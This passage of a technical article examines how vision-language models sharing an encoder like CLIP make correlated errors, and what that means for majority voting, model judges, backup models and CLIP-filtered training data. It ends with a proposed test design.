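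A second group of experiments used CLIP and photographs of celebrities' faces. One model had to detect earrings and another a necklace, and the researchers measured how often both failed on the same photograph. The models were either linear probes on frozen CLIP vectors, fine-tuned versions of CLIP, or networks of the same design trained from random weights. As expected, the linear probes had a higher $H$ than the fine-tuned models. But the models trained from random weights had the highest $H$, even though they shared no pretrained weights.

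Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the quirks of the same small set of photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it from doing so. A shared encoder can therefore also make models fail together less often.

### How much do models' errors overlap?

The largest measurements of shared errors come from text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more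 accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

The closest evidence for VLMs comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models from eight families on three sets of questions about images. It correlated the scores of each pair of models question by question.

| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective number of the 17 models |
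|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (VQAv2) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| Objects and relations (GQA) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 |

Bugaud calculates the effective number of independent models from the whole table of correlations rather than from their average. With the simpler formula, which uses the average, the 17 models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones on VQAv2.

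These figures are weak evidence about encoders. Models in a family also share a language model and training data, and three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models are versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The families also don't match the encoders. LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 both use SigLIP but belong to different families, while LLaVA-NeXT is grouped with LLaVA-OneVision even though it uses OpenAI's CLIP. Regrouping Bugaud's results by encoder would be an easy first check. Some of the correlation across families also comes from the questions, since an ambiguous question lowers every model's score.

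Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested frozen encoders directly, but in medical segmentation, where a model outlines something such as a polyp or a tumour. They used 11 encoders, including two of OpenAI's CLIP models, DINOv2 and several networks trained on labelled photographs. They trained a very simple output layer on each encoder four times, with different random starting conditions, and correlated the quality of the outlines image by image.

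Across five tasks, the average correlation was between 0.87 and 0.96 for models with the same encoder or one from the same DINOv2 release, and between 0.23 and 0.68 for all other pairs. In a larger set of 17 encoders, the researchers also separated different encoders of the same family, such as two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP:

| What two models share | Average correlation, range over five tasks |
|---|---|
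| The same encoder weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The encoder family, but not the weights | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.19 to 0.65 |

Sharing weights therefore matters far more here than sharing a type of training. The difference remained when Choi and colleagues adjusted for each image's difficulty, so it isn't just because some images are hard for every model. But the models with the same encoder differed only in the random starting weights of a tiny output layer. Two VLMs with the same encoder usually have different language models with billions of parameters, which leaves much more room for their errors to differ. The top row is therefore best read as an upper limit for VLMs.

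Even models with different encoders often failed on the same images. Choi and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if it was among roughly the worst third, and formed groups of four models, each with a different encoder. On average, such a group was equivalent to between 1.6 independent models (for polyps) and 2.9 (for the optic disc in photographs of the eye).

### Voting, judging and backup models

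Several common safeguards rely on models making different mistakes. One is to ask several VLMs and take the most common answer. In Bugaud's tests, this helped with reading text but not with the other questions:

| Test | Best single model (%) | Majority vote of 17 (%) | Best answer from any of the 17 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| TextVQA | 82.9 | 85.7 | 94.2 |
| GQA | 64.3 | 63.7 | 83.4 |

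The last column shows the score that would result from always picking the best answer any model gave. A simple vote misses most of that potential. On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it, even with votes weighted by each model's accuracy. Bugaud recovered some of the loss by training a classifier to choose among the proposed answers based on how many models and families supported each one and how accurate those models were. The classifier beat the weighted vote by 0.7 points on VQAv2 and 2.5 points on GQA.

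Text models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Asking one model several times helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that repeated samples from the same language model behave almost like copies of one vote.

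Developers also use one model to judge another's answers. A judge that shares a fault with the model it judges will tend to accept the wrong answers that fault causes. In the example with the shared fault, a second model is also wrong on 35% of the images that the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. If there are two possible answers and the judge rejects any answer that differs from its own, it would catch 65% of the errors instead of 90%.

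Kim and colleagues observed this effect in text. When they used one language model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It often overrated models from its own company by more. Larger panels of judges don't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine language-model judges are equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. The best single judge beat the panel on two of three datasets and trailed it by 0.2 points on the third.

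VLM judges may also neglect the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) altered the question, image or answer in more than 1,800 examples and gave them to 26 multimodal models to judge. Many of the judges overlooked important visual or textual evidence. The test examines each judge separately, so it doesn't show whether judges overlook the same details as the models they evaluate.

The 35% also applies to a backup model that takes over when the first one fails. Buying the backup from another vendor doesn't guarantee independence, since two vendors may start from the same published encoder and commercial vendors often don't disclose theirs. Kim and colleagues found that two text models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A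 buyer can learn more by running both models on a sample of its own images and counting how often both fail on the same image.

### Training data filtered by CLIP

Models can also inherit CLIP's weaknesses without using its weights, through training data filtered with CLIP. Many captions in web collections have nothing to do with their images. To remove them, some dataset builders compute the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its caption, and keep only pairs above a threshold. Other developers then train new encoders or whole VLMs on the remaining pairs.

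Such a filter can't catch caption errors that barely change CLIP's similarity score. If a photograph shows a dog facing left, the captions "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" get nearly the same score, so the filter keeps or discards both. The filter may also remove useful examples. CLIP recognises polar bears less reliably on grass than on snow, so a correctly captioned bear on grass is more likely to fall below the threshold, and later models would then be trained on fewer such images.

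Westerhoff and colleagues' tests suggest that this kind of inheritance happens. Misleading handwritten words fooled an encoder trained on CLIP-filtered pairs more often than one trained on the unfiltered collection. One possible reason is that CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions, so the filter favours images with text. This single comparison covers only one weakness and doesn't show how much of CLIP's trouble with direction or position passes on in the same way.

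If someone tampered with the published weights of a popular encoder, the change would reach every model that loads them.

### The case for sharing an encoder

A common encoder lets researchers study a fault once and apply the finding to many models. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) does this with MultiMon, a method that collects cases in which CLIP's text encoder wrongly treats two inputs as alike, then has a language model sort them into types and write new examples. The new examples caused failures in every text-to-image, text-to-video and text-to-3D system tested, probably because all of them used CLIP to encode the text. Because the experiment concerns CLIP's text encoder, it applies to image encoders in VLMs only by analogy.

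A fault in a shared encoder is harder to fix for every model at once than it is to find. According to the same paper, repairing CLIP's vectors wouldn't be enough, since most systems built on them would need retraining. Whether a VLM needs retraining depends on the repair. Schlarmann and colleagues' hardened encoder works in a finished LLaVA without retraining, but the gains in visual detail from un²CLIP came after its developers trained LLaVA again. Each VLM developer would have to repeat that training.

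The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning makes copies of an encoder diverge. The CLIP experiment with celebrity photographs suggests that it does, but the medical study suggests otherwise. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders to outline the optic cup, a part of the eye, the average correlation between models with the same starting weights or release stayed at 0.87 or fell to 0.86, depending on the training speed. The correlation between models with different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.66 or 0.58. After fine-tuning, a group of four different encoders was worth 1.6 to 1.7 independent models, down from 2.4. On polyps, the value of such a group barely changed.

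The likely reason is that all the encoders were fine-tuned on the same images and learned the same tendencies from them. If VLM developers fine-tune on different data, their copies of an encoder might diverge more. Where they all use the same public instruction data, fine-tuning could make different encoders more alike.

A broader objection is that the encoder is only one of several shared parts. Many VLMs also use related language models and overlapping training data, and Kim and colleagues found correlated errors among text models, which have no image encoder. Veikherman and colleagues attribute most of LLaVA's errors on colour, material and shape to poor use of information that the encoder supplied. If that holds for other questions, much of the overlap in VLMs' errors would remain even if each had a different encoder.

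Using a variety of encoders also makes individual models less accurate if the alternatives are weaker. For example, three VLMs with unrelated encoders might make independent errors but each err on 15% of images instead of 10%.

| Three VLMs | One model wrong (%) | Majority wrong (%) | All three wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder with a common fault | 10 | 4.4 | 3.04 |
| Different, weaker encoders | 15 | 6.1 | 0.34 |

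The shared encoder is the better choice, despite its flaw, for someone who uses a single model or a majority vote. The different encoders are better for a system that calls in a person whenever the three models disagree, because that system misses an error only when all three give the same wrong answer.

In Bugaud's results, giving each family one combined vote, weighted by that family's accuracy, lowered the TextVQA score from 85.9% to 85.3%, because two of the models, Phi-4 and InternVL3, answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The models best at reading text were concentrated in one family, Qwen2.5-VL, whose influence the method reduced.

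### How to test the encoder's effect

Independence is a poor baseline for testing whether VLMs with the same encoder err on the same questions, because even unrelated models tend to fail together on hard images. Suppose three models with nothing in common each err on 2% of easy images and 18% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Each model's average error rate is 10%, so independence predicts that all three fail together on 0.1% of images, but they actually do so on 0.29%. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, finds that signs of excessive agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst changes what counts as independence or which models and questions to include.

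A better test would compare VLMs in pairs on the same questions, first varying the encoder while keeping the language model fixed, then doing the reverse. Wang and colleagues already used the first setup to study how altered images transfer between encoders, but not to study ordinary errors.

The 210 VLMs that Yang and colleagues built from 70 encoders and three language models are almost ready-made for the full test, and the researchers offer the code and trained models publicly. The models form three groups of pairs:

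| Pair of VLMs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same encoder, different language models | 210 |
| Same language model, different encoders | 7,245 |
| Different encoders and language models | 14,490 |

For each pair, researchers would compute Cohen's kappa and record how often the two models give the same wrong answer. If the encoder matters, pairs with the same encoder should agree more on errors than pairs that share neither the encoder nor the language model. Comparing same-encoder pairs with pairs that share only the language model would show which part matters more. The test would not measure how much shared training data contributes to agreement, because all the pairs share it.

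The pairs in each group should have similar accuracy, and the questions shouldn't come from a test built on CLIP's failures, such as MMVP. Two of the three language models are from the Qwen series, so pairs that include the third, SmolLM2, would give a cleaner estimate of the encoder's effect. Retraining some of the VLMs from a different random start would show how much two nearly identical models agree. Yang and colleagues kept every encoder frozen and used small language models, so the effect could be weaker in larger VLMs with fine-tuned encoders.

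The same models could be used to test whether VLMs need shared encoder weights to make the same mistakes. Suppose two VLMs with separately trained caption encoders agree on errors more often than a pair in which one VLM has a caption encoder and the other a self-supervised one. Then the type of training produces common mistakes even without shared weights, and switching to another CLIP-family encoder would give only limited protection.
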